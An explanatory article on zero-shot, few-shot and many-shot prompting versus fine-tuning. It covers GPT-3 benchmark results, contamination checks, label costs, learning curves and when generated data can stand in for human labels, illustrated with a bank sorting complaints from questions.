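# Few-shot and zero-shot language models, and when generated data can replace human training data

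## Pre-training, prompting and fine-tuning: what task-specific data are for

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is unlikely. To write text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A large language model computes the probabilities with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers also measure the amount of training text in tokens.

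Until about 2019, anyone who wanted software to sort or interpret text usually collected examples of the task, had people label each one with the right answer, and trained a model on the result. Then researchers found that a model that was good enough at predicting words could take a typed request and continue it with the answer. Jurafsky and Martin call this a revolution. Examples of the task, or task-specific data, are still needed because models do some tasks poorly without them. The remaining questions are how many examples a task needs and whether a language model can write them when people can't. Researchers call examples written by a model generated data, or synthetic data.

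### Pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the network learns from general text before anyone has a particular task in mind. Developers start with random weights, so the first predictions are useless. The network predicts each word of a running text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word likelier in that context. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game devised by the information theorist Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and is told the right letter after a miss. Nobody has to label anything, because the next word is already in the text.

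The network learns much more than spelling and grammar. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and completing a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies with "flowers" requires grouping the three in one category. Training develops these abilities, without anyone setting out to teach them, because they help predict the next word.

Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported training OpenAI's GPT-3, the model that made prompting famous, on 300 billion tokens. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many.

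Developers have mostly gathered such text from the public internet at virtually no cost, as Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, point out. They also priced the alternative. Suppose a developer had to pay people to write the text from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour. For every one of the 64 models they examined, the text would then cost at least ten times as much as the training run. General text is cheap, in other words, because people wrote it for reasons of their own. Hardly anyone, for reasons of their own, writes out ten thousand messages to a bank and marks each one "complaint" or "question". (Developers now generate some of the general text as well, roughly 10 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's case, but that text serves no single task.)

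### One task, four ways

Take that bank. It wants to sort incoming messages into complaints and questions, and it has a pre-trained model to hand.

The simplest way to use a pre-trained model for a task is to write an instruction, such as "Decide whether the following customer message is a complaint or a question." The user adds the message, ends with "Answer:", and lets the model continue the text. This input is called the prompt. If the model gives "complaint" a higher probability than "question" as the next word, the message is classified as a complaint. Giving the model an instruction without worked examples is called zero-shot use. It works because web pages contain many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question. Most commercial models have also gone through instruction tuning, a later round of training on a large collection of instructions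 with good answers, which helps them follow new instructions.

Now a customer writes, "Why have you charged me twice?" This is grammatically a question, but the bank would surely call it a complaint, and the instruction doesn't cover the case. Brown and colleagues noted that zero-shot use can be unfairly hard for this reason. Their example is a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, where even a person would have to guess at the format and what to include. One worked example may settle how to label the customer's message. Adding the message to the prompt with "complaint" after it makes this one-shot use.

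Prompting with more than one example is called few-shot use. Brown and colleagues typically fitted 10 to 100 examples into a prompt, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) built a set of real classification tasks, two of them close to the bank's: spotting complaints among tweets, and sorting online banking queries into 77 categories. Their GPT-3 prompts put the instruction first, then some labelled examples, then the text to classify. For each new text, they chose the labelled examples most similar to it. If a text was too long, they shortened it but kept its label. Prompt length is less of a problem now, since the K2 Team extended its models' input to 512,000 tokens.

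Examples in the prompt do not change the model's weights, so they have no effect once the bank leaves them out. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning, though "learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach a model something new or help it recognise a task from pre-training. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples. The pre-training text or instruction-tuning data may still have included thousands of sorted complaints.

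Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the weights. The bank collects labelled messages and continues training the model on them, with the correct label as the word to predict. Brown and colleagues say this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Afterwards the model needs no examples in its prompt, and a small, cheap model may be enough. But the bank has to collect a new training set for every new task, and would probably have to relabel the old one if it added a category for cancellations. If the training set is narrow and most of its complaints happen to mention a card, the model can also come to rely on the word "card" and misclassify complaints about mortgages.

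Companies have been shifting from the fourth way towards the other three. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of its GPT-4o model to customers in August 2024, but since May 2026 its announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), has carried a notice that the company is winding the service down. According to OpenAI's timetable, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May, and nobody can start a new job from 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, notes that managed fine-tuning is still available for Google and Anthropic models and that anyone can fine-tune an open model.

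### What "task data" can mean

People who say they lack data for a task may lack any of several things, and the remedy depends on which.

The bank has plenty of raw inputs, which are the messages themselves, but it is probably short of labels, which are the categories assigned to them. Alex and colleagues gave each of their tasks 50 labelled examples because, in their experience with users of a classification tool, people will label about that many when they have a few thousand unlabelled ones. The bank can't easily pick a balanced 50 without reading every message first, so it labels 50 at random, and a category that makes up one message in fifty will appear once on average. With 77 kinds of query, 50 examples can't cover them all.

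If the bank wants a model to reply to the messages, someone has to write good replies to train it on, which takes longer than giving each message a one-word label. Preference judgements are cheaper to collect. A person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen reply only has to be better than the other, so it may still be wrong. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the usual way to train on these judgements, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores then guide further training of the first. Preference data can still be expensive. According to Lambert, a contract typically runs for about six weeks, and one at around $500,000 is on the small side.

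The last kind is the test set, labelled examples kept out of training so that the bank can measure how often the model is right. The bank needs these even when it needs none of the other kinds. If it uses a zero-shot prompt and labels nothing, it doesn't know how many complaints it is missing. It also can't rely entirely on a language model to label the test set, because a score against machine-made labels measures agreement with the model that made them.

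Models train on far less data after pre-training than during it. For Olmo 3, a family of open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training text and 45 billion tokens for instruction tuning and later stages, less than 1% as much. Unlike the pre-training text, however, the data for these later stages have to be made on purpose.

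### Where scarcity comes from

The obstacle to collecting ordinary human labels is money, though sometimes the amount is small. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), paid workers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for $416, or 8.3 cents a label. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent each. Human labels can cost more than their advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged what the word "they" referred to for $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Machine labels can also be expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost of about $0.36 an example for GPT-5.2 Pro, a much more expensive model than GPT-5.2, which is not far from the £0.41 for a set of three crowdworkers' labels.

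Experts are harder to hire because there are few of them and they have other work. The Chinese legal study *LexPilot* (2026) paid undergraduates $7 an hour to draft clients' questions, and paid two people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour to read all 800 drafts. These wages are modest. A hospital that needs cardiologists will pay much more, and may not find any who have time.

Labelled examples of rare events are expensive to collect. If one message in a thousand reports a fraud, the bank must label about 100,000 messages to find a hundred frauds, which costs $8,300 at 8.3 cents a label. Other texts are plentiful but can't be shared outside the organization that holds them, such as medical notes, court files and the bank's own correspondence. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists both cost and privacy as limits on labelled collections, and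 includes rare phenomena and languages with little text among the cases where generated data might help.

Languages with little text lack data for pre-training as well as labels. The world has about 7,000 languages. Google trained its Gemini models on 140 of them, by Jurafsky and Martin's count, and the Chinese developer Qwen trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. Speakers of most other languages can't rely on pre-training the way the bank can.

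Some tasks are so new that there are no examples to label. When the bank has just launched a product, for instance, it has no complaints about it yet. Websites that remove harmful posts constantly have this problem. For harms that are still emerging, or for which a developer has too few samples, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a model that sorts posts by a written policy in its prompt. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

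### Labelling texts, or writing them too

A language model can supply task-specific training data in two ways, which *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares. In the first, the texts are real and the model only labels them. The bank runs its 20,000 old messages through a few-shot prompt and keeps the answers, which are machine labels. In the second, the model writes the texts as well. The bank asks for twenty messages from customers complaining about a double charge, and labels every message it gets back as a complaint because that is what it asked for. These are generated data in the full sense, as opposed to human data, which people wrote or labelled.

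Ding and colleagues often split the writing into steps. To get sentences about heads of government, they first had GPT-3 list pairs of a country and a leader, then write a sentence containing each pair. In another version they took the pairs from Wikidata, a public database, so the facts came from outside the model. The bank could do the same with a list of grievances, or with the real grievances in its own records.

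When a model labels real customer messages, the text is what customers sent, typos included, but the labels may be wrong. Generated messages may be unlike anything a customer would write, even if their labels are correct.

The model that writes the training data is the generator, and the model that trains on them is the student. They can be the same model, but the student is often much smaller. A smaller student can be useful even if the generator can already do the task, such as telling a complaint from a question. Ding and colleagues used BERT as the student for practical reasons. GPT-3 was too large to run cheaply in everyday service, and its users couldn't install it on their own machines, whereas BERT, an older and far smaller model, was easy to run.

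A generator is usually guided by a few human-written examples, called seed examples. They show the model what to write, much as few-shot examples show it how to classify. In *LexPilot*, the two legal experts wrote one complete and one deliberately incomplete client question for each of 36 grounds for a lawsuit, and these set the wording of the generated questions. Each expert spent seven hours on this, so at $15 an hour the seed examples cost $210.

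## Benchmark scores without task training, from GPT-3 to 2026

Before the bank pays anyone to write seed examples, it should find out how well a model does without task training. Researchers usually estimate this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GPT-3 is the natural place to start because Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen benchmarks without changing its weights.

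### GPT-3 against fine-tuned models

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, roughly 500 times as many as BERT-Large. Brown and colleagues tested it on each task zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, and compared the results with published scores from fine-tuned models.

The most useful comparison is SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of reading and inference. GPT-3 got 32 examples per test, or 256 in all, and averaged 71.8 out of 100. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. The averages hide a lot, as six of the eight tests show (the figures are percentages of correct answers):

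| Test | What the model has to decide | GPT-3, 32 examples | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or result of a third | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news story | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
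| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

Brown and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per test, or fewer than 64 in total, to outscore BERT-Large, which was trained on 125,000. The crossover point is approximate because they ran GPT-3 on the development questions, a labelled set that researchers use for tuning, while BERT-Large's score came from the test questions.

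BERT-Large was a weak baseline, though. The best fine-tuned system scored 17 points higher than GPT-3, so in 2020 anyone who needed top accuracy and could afford labels still had good reason to collect them.

The size of the gap also varied widely by test. On COPA, GPT-3 came within three points of the best system. On WiC it scored about the same as random guessing, and rephrasing the prompt in several ways didn't help. It did almost as badly on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote over three rounds to fool models. The model must say whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Guessing gets about 33%, and GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds.

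WiC and ANLI both involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 may be weak at this because it processes text only from left to right, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap. They did not test this explanation.

### What the examples added

Examples would add nothing if a model could already do a task from the instruction, so Brown and colleagues looked for cases where they added a lot by inventing some tasks that were unlikely to appear on the web. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to recover "succession". On 10,000 such words, GPT-3 got 8.3% right from the instruction alone, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with 100.

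Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 really does learn such tasks from the prompt, though they couldn't be certain that nothing similar was in the training text. A more modest reading is that the examples made it clear what the task was. They plainly did so on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the bare passage shows that exactly one word is missing, so a model may reasonably continue the sentence instead. A few fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4%. (Later research on why examples help has a section to itself.)

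GPT-3 correctly read fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, even with 100 examples in the prompt. Part of the difficulty may be that the model receives text as tokens, not as separate letters.

### Had GPT-3 already seen the questions?

GPT-3's pre-training text came largely from the web, and so did many of the benchmarks. If the training text contained the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination, a high score might reflect memorization.

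Brown and colleagues tried to keep benchmark text out of GPT-3's training data. Before training, they searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both, and deleted the match from the training data along with 200 characters around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged every test question that shared a run of words with GPT-3's training text (8 to 13 words for most benchmarks), then scored the model again on the remaining "clean" questions. If memorization had inflated the original score, the clean score should be lower.

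GPT-3's scores usually stayed about the same when questions that may have overlapped with its training text were removed. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged 61% of the questions in ReCoRD, but removing them only lowered the score from 89.5% to 88.2%. In WiC and COPA, the paper flagged fewer than one question in ten, and the scores hardly moved. Many of the flags were false alarms. The paper flagged 94% of the questions in DROP, a reading test, but in every match that was checked, the training text contained the passage and not the question or the answer.

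On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the clean score was three points lower. The training text contained 132 of the 273 pronoun puzzles in the Winograd test, though in a different format. Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk and left out several benchmarks that appeared almost in full in the training text.

The check has two weaknesses. The clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged, which could hide or mimic the effect of memorization. A search for matching words will also miss paraphrases and translations. The results above are reassuring about GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores, but they can't rule out that its training data contained the questions in some form.

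### Where models stand in 2026

Benchmarks that were hard for GPT-3 are now too easy to separate the leading models, so researchers have written harder ones. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from difficult questions in many academic disciplines. The best model they tested answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). These models are probably not limited by a lack of general knowledge.

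The bank may find it more useful to know how often models get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The models had no examples or tools. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

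Kelly and colleagues then made the test stricter. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered every variant correctly on each of four tries, for sixteen correct answers in total. The average for the same five models dropped to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

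Some of this would happen even if errors fell at random, because a model that was right 97% of the time would then get all sixteen tries right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The leading models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

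The gap probably exaggerates the trouble the bank would have. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it, so the set consists of weak spots and is a poor guide to the average query. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in perceiving an image, which hardly matter for typed messages. One person working alone got only 90.8% of the original questions right, although nobody measured how consistent people were over sixteen tries.

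Contamination is less of a worry here than it was with GPT-3. The questions are new, Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of them, and 16 of the 18 models came out after collection ended.

### Do examples still help?

GPT-3 was only pre-trained. Most people now use models that have also been instruction-tuned, and many of these have been further trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Examples in the prompt probably help these models less than they helped GPT-3.

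Worked examples in the prompt seem to help very little on mathematics problems. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models on school and competition problems with and without them. The examples appeared to help at first because the standard scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, while models without examples often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. After Cheng and colleagues fixed the program, models given only the instruction did as well as models given examples, or better. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference for the larger models. Only older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained much from the examples.

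*FewMMBench* (2026) tests models that take in both images and text. Here too, four or eight examples made little difference to the scores of instruction-tuned models, while some models without instruction tuning gained more than ten points. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also reports that the scores of models that have only been pre-trained can change substantially with the quality and length of the examples. Instruction tuning seems to teach models much of what they previously learned from a few examples in the prompt.

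Examples can still help on tasks that instruction tuning is unlikely to have covered. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on questions about specialist images from materials science. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 52.2% with no examples and 73.5% with 16, though some other models didn't improve. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes an artificial task in which fruit names stand for points on a network and the model must work out which fruit lies two steps to the right of another. More examples helped the stronger models substantially, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored over 80% with 32 examples and its reasoning switched off.

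Examples don't always help with an unfamiliar task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 61.1% without examples and 60.4% with three, though it had plenty of room to improve. Three examples may be too few to convey what makes research succeed, since much smaller models did better after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pairs.

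Examples can also reduce accuracy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five open reasoning models long worked solutions to similar problems. On a 2025 mathematics competition, including one solution cut accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and including three cut it by up to 35%. The models tended to treat the new problem as if it were the old one and copied steps that didn't apply.

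In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models improved when given more worked solutions. Qwen3-14B, for instance, rose from 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the comparison starts at 16 examples and so doesn't show that 16 were better than none. The choice of examples probably matters too. Wang and colleagues picked the solutions most similar to each problem, but when Chung and colleagues tried that, it worked worse than picking the least similar ones, perhaps because two geometry problems can look alike and need quite different methods.

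In classification, by contrast, similar examples work well. Chung and colleagues tested this on sorting banking queries into 77 categories, the same kind of task as the bank's, and the most similar examples consistently beat the least similar. Two nearly identical questions probably belong in the same category.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

GPT-3's prompt could hold at most about 100 short examples. Current models accept prompts hundreds of times longer, so the bank could put all of its labelled messages in the prompt and skip fine-tuning. Researchers call this many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues did much of the early work on it in 2024, and Chung and colleagues cite them for the finding that prompts with dozens to hundreds of examples can perform competitively with fine-tuning.

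The number of examples worth adding to a prompt seems to depend on the number of categories. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested up to 128 examples for detecting illicit promotion. With two labels, most of the gain had come by 16 to 32 examples, which makes sense because 32 examples are enough to illustrate two categories thoroughly. With many labels, every model was still improving at 128. On this evidence, the bank's complaint-or-question task would need a short prompt, and the 77-way version would need a very long one.

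Adding more examples to a prompt can eventually lower a model's score. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on a set of science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512, and ran out of memory at 1,024. Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 256 examples on a different task. These are small models, and larger ones may be less affected. But according to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues also found that the longest prompt isn't always the best.

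The bank also has to send the examples again with every message, which adds to the running cost. With 1,000 examples of 30 words each, the model would have to process 30,000 words to sort one short complaint, unless the software could store and reuse that computation. Fine-tuning costs more at the start but much less per message.

### What a score can't tell the bank

If a model scores 97% on a public text-classification benchmark, the bank still doesn't know whether it will classify "Why have you charged me twice?" as the bank would, because the score measures agreement with the people who labelled the benchmark, and the bank has its own rule for what counts as a complaint. Models may also favour the usual reading of a case when the details call for another. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model overlooked what the question said and either answered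 the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Published few-shot scores may also depend on more labels than the prompt contains. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that such results are too optimistic when researchers use a large labelled set to choose their settings. Brown and colleagues did this to some extent with GPT-3. When a benchmark had a separate development set, they used it to test prompts with different numbers of examples and kept the number that scored best. If the bank has only 50 labelled messages, it can't compare settings in the same way.

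Small tests of prompting have the same problem. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on 200 news articles. Adding one example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.53 to 0.86 (out of 1) and lowered Llama 4 Scout's from 0.88 to 0.69. These results come from a single task and one fixed choice of examples, so they are weak evidence about either model in general, but they are a good reason for the bank to try its prompt both with and without examples.

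The bank can settle most of this with a fairly large test set of its own messages. If the model gets 45 out of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 450 out of 500, the range narrows to about 87% to 92%. At 8.3 cents a label, which is what the TikTok comments cost, 500 labels come to $41.50.

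## Learning curves: how many labelled examples a prompt or a pre-trained model saves

With 500 labelled test messages, the bank can estimate how often its prompt is right. Suppose the prompt is right 88% of the time and the bank wants 95%. The bank then has to guess whether labelling more messages and training a model on them would reach 95%, and how many it would need. Researchers study this with learning curves.

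### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of labelled examples in its training set. To draw one, a researcher trains the same model on 10 examples, then on 20, 50, 100 and so on, and scores it on the same test set each time. Most curves climb steeply and then flatten out, so the horizontal axis is often logarithmic, which gives the step from 10 to 100 examples as much room as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A zero-shot prompt appears as a flat line.

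The vertical distance between two learning curves shows how much better one method scores with the same number of labelled examples. The horizontal distance shows how many fewer examples one method needs to reach the same score. If one method reaches 85% with 300 labels and another needs 700, the first saves 400 labels, or about $33 at 8.3 cents each. If the curves cross, the method that started behind is the better choice beyond the crossover point.

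Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, measured what pre-training saves in a deliberately small case. They trained networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, on 10,000 short sums that never used zero as a number. They had first pre-trained some of the networks on English text with digits and mathematical symbols removed. None of the networks could handle zero without examples of it. With tens or hundreds of examples they improved a lot, and the pre-trained ones needed about half as many to reach the same accuracy. Pre-training would probably save the bank more than half of its examples, because Zeng and colleagues purposely kept sums out of the pre-training text, whereas ordinary web text includes complaints.

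### What a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, asked how many labelled examples a developer saves by putting a prompt around the text during fine-tuning. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned a classifier by attaching a new output layer, called a head, with one output per category. These outputs have no meaning at first, so the model has to learn from the examples alone that, say, output 1 stands for "complaint".

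The alternative is to keep the layer that predicts words and turn the task into filling a blank. For BoolQ, the test with yes-or-no questions about a passage, Le Scao and Rush wrote "Based on the previous passage" before the question and left a blank after it. The model's answer was whichever word, "yes" or "no", it gave the higher probability in the blank. They fine-tuned the model in both versions, whereas GPT-3 used prompts instead of fine-tuning.

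Le Scao and Rush trained RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, on eight tasks. Their training sets ranged from 10 examples to all the available data, and they repeated each run four times, for 1,892 runs in all.

They then needed one number for the horizontal distance between two curves, which changes with the height at which one measures it. They took the band of accuracies that both curves reach, worked out the area between the curves inside that band, and divided it by the band's height:

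data advantage = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ from a to b of [H(y) − P(y)] dy

Here a and b are the lowest and highest accuracies in the band, H(y) is the number of examples the head version needs to reach accuracy y, and P(y) is the number the prompt version needs. Suppose the band runs from 70% to 80%, and the prompt saves 200 examples at the bottom and 600 at the top, with the saving growing linearly in between. The area between the curves is then 4,000 and the band is 10 percentage points high, so the data advantage is 400 examples.

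The table below gives results for five of the tasks. The two right-hand columns come from a control experiment in which Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words, such as "yes" and "no", with random first names. The prompt still contained the question and the blank, but the words for the blank no longer gave the model any information.

| Task | Examples saved by the full prompt | Saved by the prompt with meaningless answer words | Further saving from meaningful answer words |
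|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from, contradict or say nothing about another) | 3,506 | 3,355 | 150 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 453 | 299 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 282 | −122 | 404 |
| CB (a small test like MNLI, with 250 examples) | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences) | −424 | −70 | −354 |

On MNLI, a prompt saves almost as many labelled examples when the answer words are names instead of meaningful words. One explanation is that the prompted model reuses its prediction layer from pre-training and, with enough examples, learns that "Kevin" means "contradicts". CB and RTE have few examples to learn this from, and there the saving comes from the meaning of the answer words. On WiC, the prompt made fine-tuning less efficient. GPT-3 also did no better than guessing on that test, so perhaps nothing in ordinary text is similar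 enough to the task for a prompt to draw on.

These estimates are rough. The margin of error on MNLI is 536 examples, and on the COPA and MultiRC tasks it is nearly as large as the saving. The 3,500 examples saved on MNLI are less than 1% of its 392,702 training examples, so a developer who has all of them would gain little from the prompt.

Putting a prompt's instructions into the training data can also save examples. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained Qwen3-14B on the code of a Python function without any examples of the function being run. The model could then carry out the function about as well as one trained on 100 worked runs. This worked only because the model had also trained on both the code and runs of other functions, and it was still less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt. For the bank, this would mean adding the rule "a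 question about an unexplained charge counts as a complaint" to the training set, alongside other rules that come with examples.

### Choosing the prompt takes examples too

Le Scao and Rush compared the classifier head with the best of several prompts for each task. Finding the best prompt takes labelled examples, which are not included on the horizontal axis of the learning curves.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) criticised much of the published work on few-shot learning for putting a handful of examples in the prompt but comparing different prompts on hundreds or thousands of others, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers have only the handful of examples, both for choosing the prompt and for filling it.

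To see how much this matters, they tested nine language models, from 82 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 41 sets of factual questions, such as where a person was born. Each set came with about 12 ways to word the prompt. They gave each model five labelled examples and picked the wording by cross-validation, which means hiding each example in turn and checking how well the model predicts it from the other four.

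Wordings picked this way scored only slightly higher than a randomly chosen wording, and 5 to 7 points below the best one. With GPT-3, this method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most of the models, the chosen wording had only a 56% chance of being better than average, and there was about a 27% chance that choosing would lower accuracy by roughly 13%. Using 40 examples instead of five didn't clearly help. The gap to the best wording is a little exaggerated because Perez and colleagues identified the best wording on the test questions, but that doesn't affect the comparison with random choice.

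Fine-tuning has the same problem with its settings, such as how long to train. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 32 examples from each of the eight tests in SuperGLUE and used the same 32 to choose the settings. The model averaged 73.0 with those settings, compared with 73.9 with settings picked at random and 77.2 with the best settings.

More recent work suggests that settings can be chosen carefully with a small labelled set, though probably not one as small as 32 examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) had the model predict each example before training on it, so that every example could be used both to compare settings and to train. With 150 examples, choosing settings this way for each task gave their largest model 72.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for the best single setting for all tasks. In *Typed Decision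 Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, by contrast, a model whose settings had to be chosen within a budget of 100 labels scored 0.51 out of 1 on financial news, and 0.64 when a large extra set was available for choosing them.

The bank should therefore count its labels in three groups: those in the prompt or training set, those used to choose between prompts or settings, and those in the test set, which must not be used for either purpose. If the bank puts 50 messages in its prompt and compares ten wordings on 500 others, it has used 550 labels, and the fair comparison, as Perez and colleagues point out, is with a model fine-tuned on all 550. The bank also can't report the best wording's score on those 500 messages as the accuracy to expect, because even if all ten wordings are really right 90% of the time, the luckiest could easily score 91% or 92%.

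### Prompting against fine-tuning

Once it counts labels fairly, the bank can ask how many it needs before it should switch from prompting a large model to fine-tuning one. Published answers range from fewer than 20 to more than 10,000, mostly because studies compare different prompted and fine-tuned models.

An early result favoured fine-tuning even for very small sets. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, started from T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of extra numbers that scale the network's internal signals up or down. With 20 to 70 examples per task, this beat few-shot prompting of models up to 16 times larger. On RAFT, a set of real classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, it scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7%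 for GPT-3. Liu and colleagues chose their settings beforehand on other tasks, which answers the objection of Perez and colleagues. But GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so the gap could come from the difference in models as well as the difference in methods.

In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, three examples in the prompt did as well as instruction tuning on 5,000. With more data, instruction tuning kept improving the models, while adding examples to the prompt eventually made them worse.

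Bornschein and colleagues held the model constant, which makes their results easier to interpret. They took three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and 23 reasoning tasks that were hard for models in 2022, and compared prompting, fine-tuning, and a combination in which the model trains on prompts that already contain worked examples and gets such prompts again when in use. The figures are average accuracies for the largest size, with 27 billion weights:

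| Method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Both together | 72.3% | 81.8% |

Fine-tuning overtakes prompting somewhere between 30 and 150 examples. Prompting gained nothing from the extra 120, even though Bornschein and colleagues reported the best of several prompt lengths. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone at both sizes, and Bornschein and colleagues estimate that it needed a third to a tenth as many examples as the alternatives to reach the same score. The prompts contained no instructions, and a sentence explaining the task might have helped the prompted model most when examples were few. A stronger model can also make up for missing labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, reached 72.8% with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, about the same as the 27-billion-weight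 model after combined training on 30 examples.

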